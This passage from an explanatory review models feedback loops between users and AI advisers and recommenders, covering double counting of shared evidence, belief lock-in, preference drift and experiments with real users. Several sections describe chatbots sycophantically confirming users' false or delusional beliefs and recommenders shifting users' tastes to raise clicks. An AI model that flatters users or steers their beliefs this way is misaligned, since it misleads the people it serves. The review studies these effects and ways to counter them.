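Nobody has measured *a* for a real user and chatbot, and it need not stay constant. A follow-up paper, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), describes a model by Gallacher in which sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. The follow-up also adds other people to the model, and finds that a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth can pull a whole network out of the delusion. However, the teachers' conviction in the model grows at a constant rate forever, so their pull eventually overcomes any fixed barrier.

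## What happens when user and adviser count the same evidence twice?

An adviser can make its user overconfident without flattering them. Suppose a user has measured the level of a pollutant four times and tells an adviser the average. The adviser has no measurements of its own, so it adopts the user's estimate. When the user asks for the adviser's view, the adviser repeats this estimate, and the user takes it for independent support. The four measurements now seem like eight. If the user reports this stronger belief and asks again, they seem like twelve, and after five round trips they seem like 24, although the estimate hasn't changed and nobody has measured anything new.

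A chatbot can absorb a user's opinion from the conversation, or from later training on what users write and prefer. If the user then treats its advice as independent of the evidence they already share, they make a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. The user in Batista and Griffiths's model makes a related mistake with replies fitted to their own hypothesis, but double counting doesn't require an adviser that favours agreement.

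### Private observations and stated beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this error in a group of people and AI systems that estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone makes one observation, which equals the true number plus normally distributed noise. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. If one observation has a precision of 1, an average of t observations has a precision of t, so we can read precision as a number of observations.

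Each party has two beliefs. The private belief is the average of that party's own observations. The stated belief also includes what others have said, and it is the only one that others can see. In the version with one user and one adviser, the user state is the user's stated belief, which consists of an estimate and a precision. The user gives the adviser a trust weight u and updates by

stated precision(t+1) = own precision(t+1) + u · adviser's stated precision(t)

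The new estimate is the average of the user's private estimate and the adviser's stated one, weighted by the two terms on the right. The adviser follows the same rule, with a trust weight v for the user. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other side, a weight of 1 means accepting its stated precision, and a weight above 1 means treating its view as more reliable than one's own.

With a weight of 1, the rule is the correct Bayesian update for two independent sources. The only error is treating the sources as independent, when each stated belief already reflects the other side's earlier statements.

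### The threshold for one user

A statement by the user reaches the adviser multiplied by v and returns multiplied by u. Each round trip therefore multiplies the echo by u · v. If the product is below 1, old echoes fade. If it is above 1, they grow exponentially, while new observations add to the precision only at a steady rate. Lock-in therefore requires

u · v > 1

At least one side must give the other's stated view more weight than its own. A user with a weight of 2 and an adviser with a weight of 0.6 meet the condition, but two parties who each give the other's view a weight of 0.99 don't.

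Qiu and colleagues prove a general version for any network of trust. Their result depends on the spectral radius of the matrix of trust weights, which is the factor by which echoes grow per step in the long run. With one user and one adviser, it equals the square root of u · v. If the spectral radius is below 1, the stated beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one party's stated belief converges to the truth with probability 0. The printed theorem refers to the private average, which always converges to the truth, but the proof is about the stated belief.

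### Overconfident, then locked in

The next table shows the results of the update rule when the user and the adviser use the same trust weight. After 100 steps, they have made 200 observations between them, so no belief can really be based on more than that. The last column gives the number of independent observations whose average would be as accurate as the user's stated estimate.

| Trust weight on each side | Stated precision after 10 steps | Stated precision after 100 steps | Actual worth after 100 steps |
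|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | 179 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 910 | 191 |
| 1.0 | 55 | 5,050 | 151 |
| 1.1 | 75 | 1.5 million | 42 |

With weights of 0.9, the echo adds nine tenths of the previous stated precision at every step. In the long run, the stated precision approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the precision that the user's private data justify. The estimate still converges to the truth, and it is more accurate than the user's private average because it includes the adviser's observations. But the user is far too sure of it, so the user's 95% interval would contain the true value only about 62% of the time. If only the user made observations, the stated precision would still approach 5.3 times the right value.

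Overconfidence without lock-in therefore starts well below the threshold. Qiu and colleagues mention overconfidence in their numerical run at the threshold but not in the run just below it.

With weights of 1.1, early observations dominate the final estimate. An observation's influence grows with each step after someone makes it, so in the long run each observation counts for 1/1.1 as much as one made a step earlier. The first ten steps supply 61% of the final estimate, and the first 25 supply 91%. After about 35 steps, the user's private average is more accurate than the stated belief, and the gap keeps widening.

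The locked-in belief is "false" only in that it never reaches the exact truth. With weights of 1.1, its typical error is about 0.15 times that of a single observation, which makes it as accurate as an average of 42 observations. With weights of 2, it would be only as accurate as an average of about five. In both cases the user's certainty grows without limit, so even a small error is permanent.

### Why a crowd locks in more easily

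The published condition is for one adviser with many users. If N counts the adviser and all its users, lock-in requires

(N − 1) · u · v > 1

With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough. The adviser adds up the precision of all 100 users as if they were independent, although each has already absorbed its previous answer. Each user contributes little to the adviser's view, but the reply reflects everyone's. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a chatbot merely shrinks the echo chamber from all users to one. The mechanism is the same with one user, but the trust needed on each side is ten times as high.

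The advantage of large numbers also depends on the adviser trusting each user as much when there are many users as when there are few. If its total trust in all users stays fixed, (N − 1) · v doesn't grow with N, and the condition is as strict as for a single user. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount large groups. For example, a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

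A crowd that does lock in ends up closer to the truth, at least if its members' errors are independent. With 100 users and weights of 0.11, echoes also grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, but the final error is typically only about 0.03 times that of one observation. An error that all users share from the start wouldn't average out.

### How much do people trust advice?

Experiments on advice suggest that most people stay below a weight of 1. Participants make an estimate, receive someone else's, and may then revise their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor, 37% towards neutral advice and 48% towards advice that seemed good. Studies of algorithmic advice cited in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mostly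 found shifts of 25% to 45%.

If both estimates seem equally precise, moving halfway toward the other party's estimate corresponds to a trust weight of 1. The three figures from Bailey and colleagues correspond to weights of about 0.47, 0.59 and 0.92. The adviser would have to give the user's view a weight of at least 1.08 to lock in a single user who thinks highly of the adviser, and 1.7 to lock in one with a neutral opinion of it. A chatbot that readily gives up its own view might reach these values, but two parties who behave like the participants in these experiments would not.

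In the model, a user moves further towards the adviser as the adviser becomes more certain, and with weights of 1.1 the user eventually moves almost the whole way. People may instead never move more than halfway, however certain the adviser sounds, which would be an even stronger barrier. Their own observations would then keep at least half the weight in every update, and their belief would converge to the truth. An average over many tasks doesn't show which of these rules people follow.

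Low trust can hide the error but doesn't remove it. With equal weights of about 0.41, the user's stated precision would eventually be exactly right, because discounting the adviser's genuine observations offsets the double counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly finds that, in single decisions, too little trust in an AI system can reduce the damage from double counting without correcting it.

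### Do users notice the echo?

The model assumes that users never suspect where the adviser's view came from, and some evidence from radiology supports this. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an earlier study found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between those predictions and what they already knew. Giving the predictions too little weight lowers u, while ignoring the overlap drives the loop.

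Ignoring overlap can do harm even without a feedback loop. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who receives one AI recommendation and wrongly treats it as independent of their own information. If the overlap is small, the recommendation helps. At intermediate overlap, it improves decisions only if the AI system is strong enough, and a weak system makes them worse. If the overlap is large, it is always better to let one of them, the person or the AI system, decide alone. The harm comes entirely from the double counting, because more information can't hurt someone who interprets it correctly.

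In the two-party model, a user who did notice the echo could subtract from the adviser's statement the part that came from the user's own previous one. The remainder would be new information, so the loop would break even if the adviser kept double counting. The user would need to know v to do this, which is hard with a commercial chatbot.

Engineers face the same problem when they combine readings from sensors that may share errors. Some use conservative rules, designed so that combining an estimate with an exact copy of itself changes nothing. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, point out that such rules also discard some genuine evidence when the sources only partly overlap.

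### Is lock-in permanent?

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, and they extend their result to trust weights that differ between users and change slowly. But the extension requires the loop to stay above the threshold. If trust falls below the threshold, the model's users recover. Suppose both weights are 1.1 for 50 steps and then drop to 0.9. The old echo then shrinks by a tenth per step, making up half of the user's belief after about 28 more steps and about 2% after 60 more.

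Recovery is possible because the model's users keep a separate private average that the adviser never influences. A real person may remember only a conclusion and not the observations behind it, and would then have much less to rely on after losing trust in the adviser.

If trust stays high, outside evidence can still help, but it has to come early. Suppose the weights are 1.1 and the user finds a source worth 1,000 observations, adds it to their private data and keeps using it. The source eventually gets about 95% of the weight in the user's belief if it is added at step 10, about 30% at step 50, and only 0.4% at step 100. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems acquire independently of people as forces against lock-in, but leave open how these interact with the loop.

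### A hundred simulated users

The paper's empirical evidence comes from an analysis of real chat logs and from simulations with language models. In the simulations, one hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, played people with opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that drew its view from the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and revised their opinions according to an assigned level of trust. Diversity of opinion fell on all four topics, and opinions ended up near one end or the other of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run of 200 rounds, the average opinion moved from around 0.5 to near 0.9.

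The loss of diversity fits the Gaussian model, but the move to the extremes doesn't. In the model, everyone ends up at a weighted average of the early evidence, so a group that starts evenly divided should settle near the middle. Part of the difference may come from the simulated people's instructions, which described the authority as having expertise, required an unambiguous stance, and limited each opinion to fewer than ten words.

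The simulations also can't show a group converging on a false belief, since the topics have no agreed answer. The simulated people made no observations that could have counteracted the echo, and Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include new evidence.

### Training a model to track its sources

The adviser can also break the loop by recognising when a report only repeats evidence it has already counted. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to do this. The models answered artificial yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve is open. Each prompt gave the prior probability, the past accuracy of several observers, and a list of reports, each identified as a new measurement or a repeat of an earlier one. The exact answer could therefore be calculated with Bayes'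 rule, counting each measurement once.

For comparison, the researchers trained one version of each model only to give the right probabilities for individual prompts. Their method adds penalties based on pairs of related prompts. It penalizes the model if its answer changes when a report is merely passed on, or if a new measurement after a chain of repeated reports doesn't change its answer by the correct amount. It applies a smaller penalty if the answer depends on the order of the reports.

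After eight repetitions of old evidence, the comparison models' answers had drifted by about 1.0 to 1.1 in log odds, enough to turn 50% into roughly 75%. The new training cut this drift by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi. The retrained models still responded to new measurements about as accurately as before, so they were not simply ignoring all reports. The comparison models' answers reflected only 3% and 7% of the correct difference between a copy and a new measurement by the same person with the same result, compared with 78% and 77% after the new training.

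Huang and colleagues then tested the models in a closed loop. In each of three rounds, the simulation added a report based on the model's own answer, and then one to three simulated people passed it on. The number of people depended on the model's confidence and on the simulated users' trust, which moved towards that confidence. After the third round, the model received one new measurement. They ran each of 64 cases twice, once with low initial trust and once with high, which gave 128 trajectories for each trained model. The table shows averages over three training runs, in log odds.

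| Model | Measure | Comparison training | New method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Drift after three rounds | 1.33 | 0.38 | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | Error in response to the new measurement | 0.70 | 0.16 | 77% |
| Phi-4-mini | Drift after three rounds | 1.10 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | Error in response to the new measurement | 0.86 | 0.12 | 86% |

The correct drift is zero, since the three rounds contain no new evidence. Some of the improvement comes from less confident models triggering fewer repetitions. That effect is small, since the average number of simulated people per trajectory fell only from 5.4 to 4.5 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 4.3 for Phi.

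The simulated people pass on reports but have no beliefs of their own, so the test covers only the adviser's half of the loop. The test also supplies the correct origin of every report.

Larger models may not need special training to avoid double counting when they are told how reports are related. Shao and colleagues told models which reports shared a source and how strongly those reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three identical copies as worth 2.9 independent reports instead of one. Telling Haiku to count each source once improved its answers when the reports were copies, but the same instruction made all three models less accurate when the reports were independent.

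The larger models did much worse when Shao and colleagues withheld exact numbers about the sources and described their dependence only in words. Opus 5.5 matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because the models no longer had everything needed to calculate that answer.

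In ordinary conversation, a chatbot may have no way to identify which reports share a source, because users seldom mention that an opinion came from the chatbot. Comparing texts only partly solves this problem. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of duplicated news, tested standard measures of similarity in meaning and found that independent reports of an event scored nearly as close to the original article as rewrites of it did.

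## Which assumptions decide whether the drift has a limit?

Drift can be unlimited in models where each output barely moves the user, yet settle within ten or twenty steps in models where each output moves the user much more. Whether it has a limit depends mainly on how the effects add up. The table shows the total effect of many outputs when the first has an effect of 0.001.

| How the nudges combine | After 100 | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
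|---|---|---|---|
| All point one way | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Directions are random (typical distance) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One way, but 1% of the accumulated effect fades at each step | 0.063 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One way, but each nudge is 1% smaller than the last | 0.063 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One way, but nudge number t is only 0.001/t | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| One way, and the accumulated effect also grows by 0.1% at each step | 0.105 | about 21,900 | about 10⁴³⁴ |

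If part of the accumulated drift fades at each step, the drift approaches a limit equal to the size of one nudge divided by the share that fades. With nudges of 0.001, that limit is 0.1 if 1% fades at each step and 1 if only 0.1% fades. At the slower rate, the drift after 100 steps is 0.095, slightly less than the 0.1 it would reach without fading.

The drift levels off at 0.1 whether the effect of each nudge fades over time or the nudges themselves shrink. Once the nudges stop, the drift halves in about 69 steps if their effects fade, but stays at 0.1 permanently if the nudges were shrinking instead.

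### The models side by side

In the next table, t is the number of interactions.

| Model | User state | Update rule | Policy | Long-run outcome | Growth of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Interest score for each item | Up by δ after a click, down by δ without one | Keeps showing the same items | No limit if δ > 0, hovers around zero if δ < 0 | For δ > 0, exponential near zero, later proportional to t |
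| Kalimeris and colleagues | The system's profile of the user | Learning step, with users keener than predicted | Softmax | No limit at a constant learning rate | About √(log t) with one item |
| Lankireddy and colleagues | Taste in a space of features | Moves ρ/t of the way to each item | Softmax | A resting point within the range of items | Levels off, often very slowly |
| Rossi and colleagues | Opinion from −1 to 1 | Weighted average of anchor, opinion and article | Side with the higher click rate, plus exploration | One of two average opinions | Levels off exponentially |
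| Mariano and Frasca | Opinion, any number | Pulls towards anchor and content | Optimal long-horizon control | One resting point, or no limit if engagement counts too much | Levels off or has no limit |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Direction of taste | Towards liked items, away from disliked ones | Repeats one item | That item or its opposite | Levels off at 90° or less |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Chance of clicking on each kind of article | Opposing articles raise the chance for the user's own side | Long-horizon | A ceiling of 75% | Exponential on average up to the ceiling |
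| Curmei and colleagues, mere exposure | Taste in a space of features | Moves a fixed share of the way to each item | Softmax | Wanders within the range of items | Levels off |
| Chandra and colleagues, unsuspecting user | Log odds of a false belief | Up or down by 0.41 per reply | Confirms the user's last statement in a share π of replies | Certainty of the truth or, if π is high enough, possibly of the falsehood | Log odds proportional to t |
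| Ghosh and colleagues | Log odds of a delusional view | Echo pushes outwards, reconsidering pulls back | Echoes the user | Indecision or one of two firm beliefs | Levels off |
| Qiu and colleagues | Estimate and its stated precision | Adds the adviser's stated precision to the user's own | Adviser does the same with the user's | Settles on the truth if u · v < 1, elsewhere if u · v > 1 | Estimate levels off, but certainty grows exponentially if u · v > 1 |

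Kasirzadeh and Evans limit the drift by assuming a ceiling, and Dean and Morgenstern by assuming that a taste has a fixed length. Planning ahead does not determine whether there is a limit. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, drift stops at the ceiling even though the system plans over a long horizon, while Jiang and colleagues get unlimited drift from systems that only rank items. We can use these models to work out where the user ends up within the allowed range, but not whether real drift has a limit.

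### Anchors and forgetting

An anchor limits drift because its pull grows with distance until it balances a push of fixed size. Forgetting also limits drift, because the user can't leave the range of the catalogue. Under the mere-exposure rule, a user who moves a tenth of the way to each item loses a tenth of the old taste each time, so after 44 showings the starting taste has less than 1% of the weight. The user may end up anywhere within the catalogue's range, so a limit on drift doesn't mean that the original taste survives.

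In the model of Jiang and colleagues, even a little forgetting would stop interest from growing without limit. If δ is 0.01 and the score x loses a small share of its value at every showing, x settles where the average gain, 0.01 · tanh(x/2), equals the loss, if we ignore random variation.

| Share lost per showing | Resting score | Click rate at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or more | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4% | 1.8 or −1.8 | 86% or 14% |
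| 0.1% | 10 or −10 | over 99.99% or under 0.01% |
| None | No limit | Approaches 100% or 0% |

When interest is near zero, it grows by 0.5% per showing, so forgetting must be at least that strong to bring the user back to zero. Weaker forgetting still limits the score but leaves two states where the user can get stuck.

### Unlimited interest, limited behaviour

At a score of 5, the user already clicks on 99.3% of showings, so raising the score to 50 can add only another 0.7 percentage points. A system that maximises clicks therefore gains almost nothing by pushing the user further, although the score may keep rising as a side effect.

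A higher score still makes it harder for the user to change back. With δ = 0.01, a user at 5 needs at least 500 showings without a click to return to zero, and a user at 50 needs at least 5,000. The same is true of beliefs. A user with log odds of 5 is 99.3% confident, and in the model of Chandra and colleagues, 13 contrary replies in a row would bring that user, if unsuspecting, back to even odds. An unsuspecting user with log odds of 50 would need 124, though a survey asking both users how sure they are would hardly distinguish them.

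### Shrinking sensitivity

If each output shifts the user less than the one before, the total drift has a limit when the shifts shrink like 1/t², where t is the number of outputs so far, but not when they shrink like 1/t. The difference may not matter in practice, because with shifts of 0.001/t, the total would reach 0.1 only after about 10⁴³ outputs.

Two related models in the survey by Dean and colleagues define the user's state as the share of each kind of content among past clicks. The state's sensitivity to new clicks depends on how the model weights old ones. Brown and Agarwal weight all past clicks equally, so each new click changes the state less than the last. In a later version, Agarwal and Brown discount older clicks, which keeps the sensitivity roughly constant. Suppose a user clicks on news 1,000 times and then on music 100 times. With equal weights, the share of music rises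 to 9%. If every click loses 1% of its weight with each new one, the share rises to 63%.

Low sensitivity also makes earlier drift hard to reverse. A user who was easy to influence at first but is now hard to influence will respond as little to corrections as to further nudges.

### Boredom reverses the feedback

Boredom makes each showing less enjoyable than the one before. The models of boredom in the survey differ mainly in whether enjoyment recovers after a break. In a model by Levine and colleagues, enjoyment of a category falls with the total number of showings and never recovers. In one by Kleinberg and Immorlica, it depends on the time since the last showing, so it recovers during a break.

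In the model by Leqi and colleagues, a user's satiation with a category rises by 1 each time the system shows it, and a fixed share of the total then carries over to the next step. Suppose that share is 0.9 and enjoyment is 1 − 0.05 · satiation. If the system shows the category at every step, satiation approaches 9 and enjoyment falls towards 0.55. Enjoyment settles at about 0.79 if the category appears every second step and 0.93 if it appears every fifth. Maximising enjoyment therefore favours varied recommendations, which works against a filter bubble.

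These models of boredom leave out lasting changes in taste. In the model of Leqi and colleagues, satiation with a category drops from 9 to below 1 within 21 steps without a showing, and the user then enjoys the category almost as much as at first. If showings also slowly raised the user's basic liking for a category, a system could avoid boredom by rotating categories while that liking built up.

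Whether repetition attracts or repels can also vary from one moment to the next. In a model by Lu and colleagues, the user's taste at each step is chosen at random from three options: a fresh draw from its original distribution, a weighted sum of past recommendations, or the negative of that sum. If attraction has a 50% chance and aversion 30%, past recommendations pull the average taste towards them with 20% of their full weight. If the two chances are swapped, the same history pushes the average taste away.

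### Three rules from psychology

Curmei and colleagues turn three psychological effects into update rules:

- *Mere exposure*: people come to like what is familiar. The taste moves a fixed share of the way towards each item.
- *Operant conditioning*: people repeat what turned out well. The taste moves towards an item that was better than expected and towards its opposite if the item was worse, and a bigger surprise causes a bigger move. The expectation is an average of past ratings in which recent ones count more.
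- *Hedonic adaptation*: people return to their usual level of happiness after a change. The taste moves a fixed share of the way back to a baseline, whatever the system shows.

One of the experiments they cite shows why a fixed push per showing is implausible. Participants saw pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised a product's rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. At that rate, 30 viewings would take a rating from the bottom of the scale to the top. Under the mere-exposure rule, the steps instead get smaller as the taste approaches the item.

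The evidence for hedonic adaptation fits the rule less well. In one experiment, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. In another, happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Both declines happened during exposure, and the satiation models describe them at least as well as a steady pull towards a baseline does.

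Together, mere exposure and hedonic adaptation give exactly the news reader's update rule, with the baseline as the anchor. The plots use strengths of 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation. At these strengths, if the system kept repeating one item, the user's long-run taste would be 91% item and 9% baseline. This is consistent with the simulations, where adaptation changed the direction of users' paths but did not stop them.

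The three rules led to different behaviour:

| Rule | Always the highest-scoring item | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Taste settles on one item | Taste keeps wandering, while ratings stay fairly steady |
| Operant conditioning | Interest rises, collapses and starts again | Milder swings |
| Hedonic adaptation | Taste returns to the baseline | Taste returns to the baseline |

The swings under operant conditioning arise because expectations lag behind ratings. As the user grows fonder of an item, their expectations catch up with their ratings, until a slight disappointment makes their liking start to fall. Ratings then fall faster than expectations, so every showing disappoints the user until the interest is gone. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycle in the psychological literature, and suggest that their formula may be wrong.

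Curmei and colleagues' proof that preferences stay bounded assumes that surprise lies between −1 and 1, but the function they use, arctan, ranges from about −1.57 to 1.57. Preferences still stay bounded with arctan, but the bound is wider if users react very strongly. The proof also leaves out the normally distributed noise that the simulations add to preferences at every step. With this noise, preferences are weakly degenerate, as in the noisy one-line model. Curmei and colleagues therefore agree with Jiang and colleagues that extreme values can occur, but disagree about the average pull on preferences far from the start.

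The policies differ too. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, a user with stronger tastes automatically gets a narrower selection. Curmei and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the profile's length in their softmax rule.

A user's tastes can stay within bounds and still never stop changing. Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that estimates the user's taste and shows only items in the direction that estimate has just moved. With mere-exposure users, it kept tastes moving in circles and beat the ordinary softmax rule on both average rating and variety. They prove that no policy can beat softmax on both measures when the user's tastes are fixed. A varied history is therefore not evidence that the system has left the user's tastes unchanged.

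The simulations don't distinguish between seeing an item and consuming it, they keep each item's features fixed, and they assume users already have a preference for every item, even those they have never seen. Relaxing these assumptions could change these results. Curmei and colleagues did not test the rules on data from a real platform and do not claim that the rules would fit such data well.

### Influences from outside the system

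Most of these models leave out what the user reads or hears elsewhere. Whether this outside information limits drift depends on whether the user responds to it more strongly as their opinion moves further from it. Suppose the news reader also gets balanced news elsewhere and gives it the same weight as the site's articles, 0.15, while the anchor's weight stays the same. The two long-run opinions then move from 0.60 to 0.40 and from −0.30 to −0.20.

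In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a steady push from outside instead moves the tipping point without removing it. If something lowers the score by 0.005 at every showing and δ is 0.01, the average step is zero at a score of 1.1, where the user clicks on 75% of showings. Interest tends to fall without limit below that score and rise without limit above it. The push would have to be at least as strong as δ to prevent unlimited growth on its own.

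In the model of Qiu and colleagues, when trust is above the lock-in threshold, outside evidence makes a difference only if it comes early.

### Recommendations that users ignore

Users also ignore many recommendations. If the news reader takes in only 20% of the articles while the anchor still acts at every step, the favourable outcome falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which is 0.10 from the anchor. In Jiang and colleagues' model, by contrast, ignoring 80% of showings entirely would only make the growth take five times as long. Ignoring some recommendations therefore lowers the limit if another influence competes with the system's, and otherwise only slows the drift.

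Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, directly varied adoption, the probability η that a user makes each choice from the system's list of 20 items instead of choosing alone. They simulated two years of shopping and music listening with eight recommendation algorithms, retrained monthly, starting from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. When users chose alone, they picked from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% their own past favourites and 20% items new to them.

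At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners who followed more recommendations had spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played. On Amazon the differences were small. But over time, consumption became less even at every adoption rate, including zero. Adoption mainly changed the starting level rather than the trend.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop narrows what people consume. But consumption also narrows at zero adoption, where users never follow a recommendation, which suggests another cause. The users' own choice rule keeps returning them to past favourites and popular items, and this creates a feedback loop even without a recommender.

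Part of the trend may come from the measure itself, which uses the number of times a user has consumed each item. Someone who has bought three items once each has a perfectly even history. If their taste stays constant and they choose among the three with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, their history still becomes less even as purchases add up.

### A changed user or a better-informed system?

Click data has the same weakness. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of sports videos and 90% of music videos. If a system starts with an even mix and ends up showing only music, its click rate rises from 70% to 90%. The same rise could occur without any change in the mix if the user came to like both kinds of video more.

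Separate click rates for sports and music would settle this simple case, but a real system also learns which songs the user likes, and this raises the click rate for music even if the user's taste stays the same. Dean and colleagues warn that a model may contain quantities that no amount of observed behaviour can determine. Most of the models they survey are meant to predict or prevent harm, and few help monitor real users.

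Comparing the system's profile of the user before and after retraining doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the profile is (1, 3) and two items have the features (2, 0) and (0, 1), which gives scores of 2 and 3. After retraining, the profile might be (3, 1) and the items (0, 2) and (1, 0). The user seems to have swapped one interest for another, but the scores are still 2 and 3 because the system has only relabelled the features. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, the user's tastes can't be separated from the system's estimate even in principle, because the estimate determines those tastes.

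A better test is to show randomly chosen items from the same fixed set at two different times. The system's model of the user then can't affect which items are shown, so a different click rate suggests that the user has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 1,500 random showings each time. That is impractical for one person, and so many showings could themselves change the user.

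Pooling many users provides enough data, but changes in opposite directions may then cancel out. A control group that gets different recommendations is also needed to show that the system caused the change.

### Stable chatbots, drifting users

Some research on long chats reports that drift levels off, but it measures the drift of the language model. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), which had no human participants, compared the word probabilities of several models with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a text in a formal style over eight turns while new instructions pushed it to be more casual. In another, language models played customers of a shop or an airline.

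The gap between the models and GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues call the level it fluctuated around a "context equilibrium". In the customer conversations, reminding the models of their goal reduced the average gap by 6 to 12%.

To test for an equilibrium, they plotted the gap's change from one turn to the next against its current size. They argue that a downward slope is a sign of a force that pulls the model back. Their slopes range from −0.96 to −2.44. But the expected slope would be about −1 even if the gap were just noise around a fixed average, independent from turn to turn, because a large value would usually be followed by a smaller one without any force pulling it back.

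The steepest slope even contradicts an equilibrium. The slope is k in the one-line model, and the swings get wider when k is below −2. With only eight turns, the estimate is probably too rough to establish either an equilibrium or widening swings. Reminders also did not lower every estimated equilibrium, as Dongre and colleagues report. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot follows the same rule in every round, so it never becomes less impartial, but the user's false belief can still grow stronger with every reply.

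## Do experiments with real users show the loop?

Researchers can test the two halves of the loop separately, asking whether a system's outputs change the user and whether a changed user alters the system's later outputs. To produce the drift in the models, both halves must act on the same people many times over, and experiments so far fall well short of that. Facebook's three-week demotion experiment, for example, changed what people saw and measured their later exposure and engagement, but not their tastes.

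### Five videos on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change users. They built a site that looks like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants answered a survey, came back about a week later, watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Some participants got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. The others got lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

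The slanted lists changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. They raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. On an attitude index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose opening video was conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04.

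The two groups' viewing differed by only 6 to 12 percentage points, or between a quarter and half of one video over four choices. The slant's effect also fades, because each list depends only on the last video. Someone who picks at random from slanted lists has a 75% chance of choosing a video on the opening video's side at the first choice, 63% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. By contrast, the news site of Rossi and colleagues shows the leading side 95% of the time for as long as that side leads.

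Suppose the reader from the news model took part in the same experiment. If each video has a weight of 0.15 and the present opinion 0.70, readers choosing at random from the slanted list would end up about 0.03 away on the index from those choosing at random from the balanced list. This difference is at the edge of what the experiments could detect, so the null result doesn't clearly rule out users who are this easy to influence. Yet in the long run, the news site moves the same reader 0.225 away from where random news would lead, which is about seven times the difference in the experiment.

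The null result excludes a large, immediate shift. Among conservatives in the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval ended at 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step to the right on every five-point question. The result is only weak evidence against small effects that add up. If each extra video from the user's own side moved their attitude permanently by 0.005, half a video would have an effect of 0.0025, and detecting it would take 64 to 256 times as many participants, but a hundred extra videos would move the user halfway across the scale. Liu and colleagues think they are already close to the number of people anyone can recruit for such long sessions, and they leave open the effects of months of exposure and the effects on small, susceptible groups.

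The survey was sensitive enough to detect some persuasion. With slanted lists, moderates ended up slightly more conservative after a conservative opening video than after a liberal one. The fourth experiment removed choice and gave 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative again affected moderates, but sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, in which nudges made the news consumption of over 2,000 frequent YouTube users more balanced but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

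### How quickly YouTube forgets

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots in place of people to test how recommendations respond to the user. The bots copied the viewing histories of real people from a US panel, so the researchers knew exactly when a simulated user changed.

In one experiment, bots copied 44 histories heavy in far-right videos and then switched to the history of a centrist. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 did not affect how fast the sidebar changed, but it made the homepage change more slowly.

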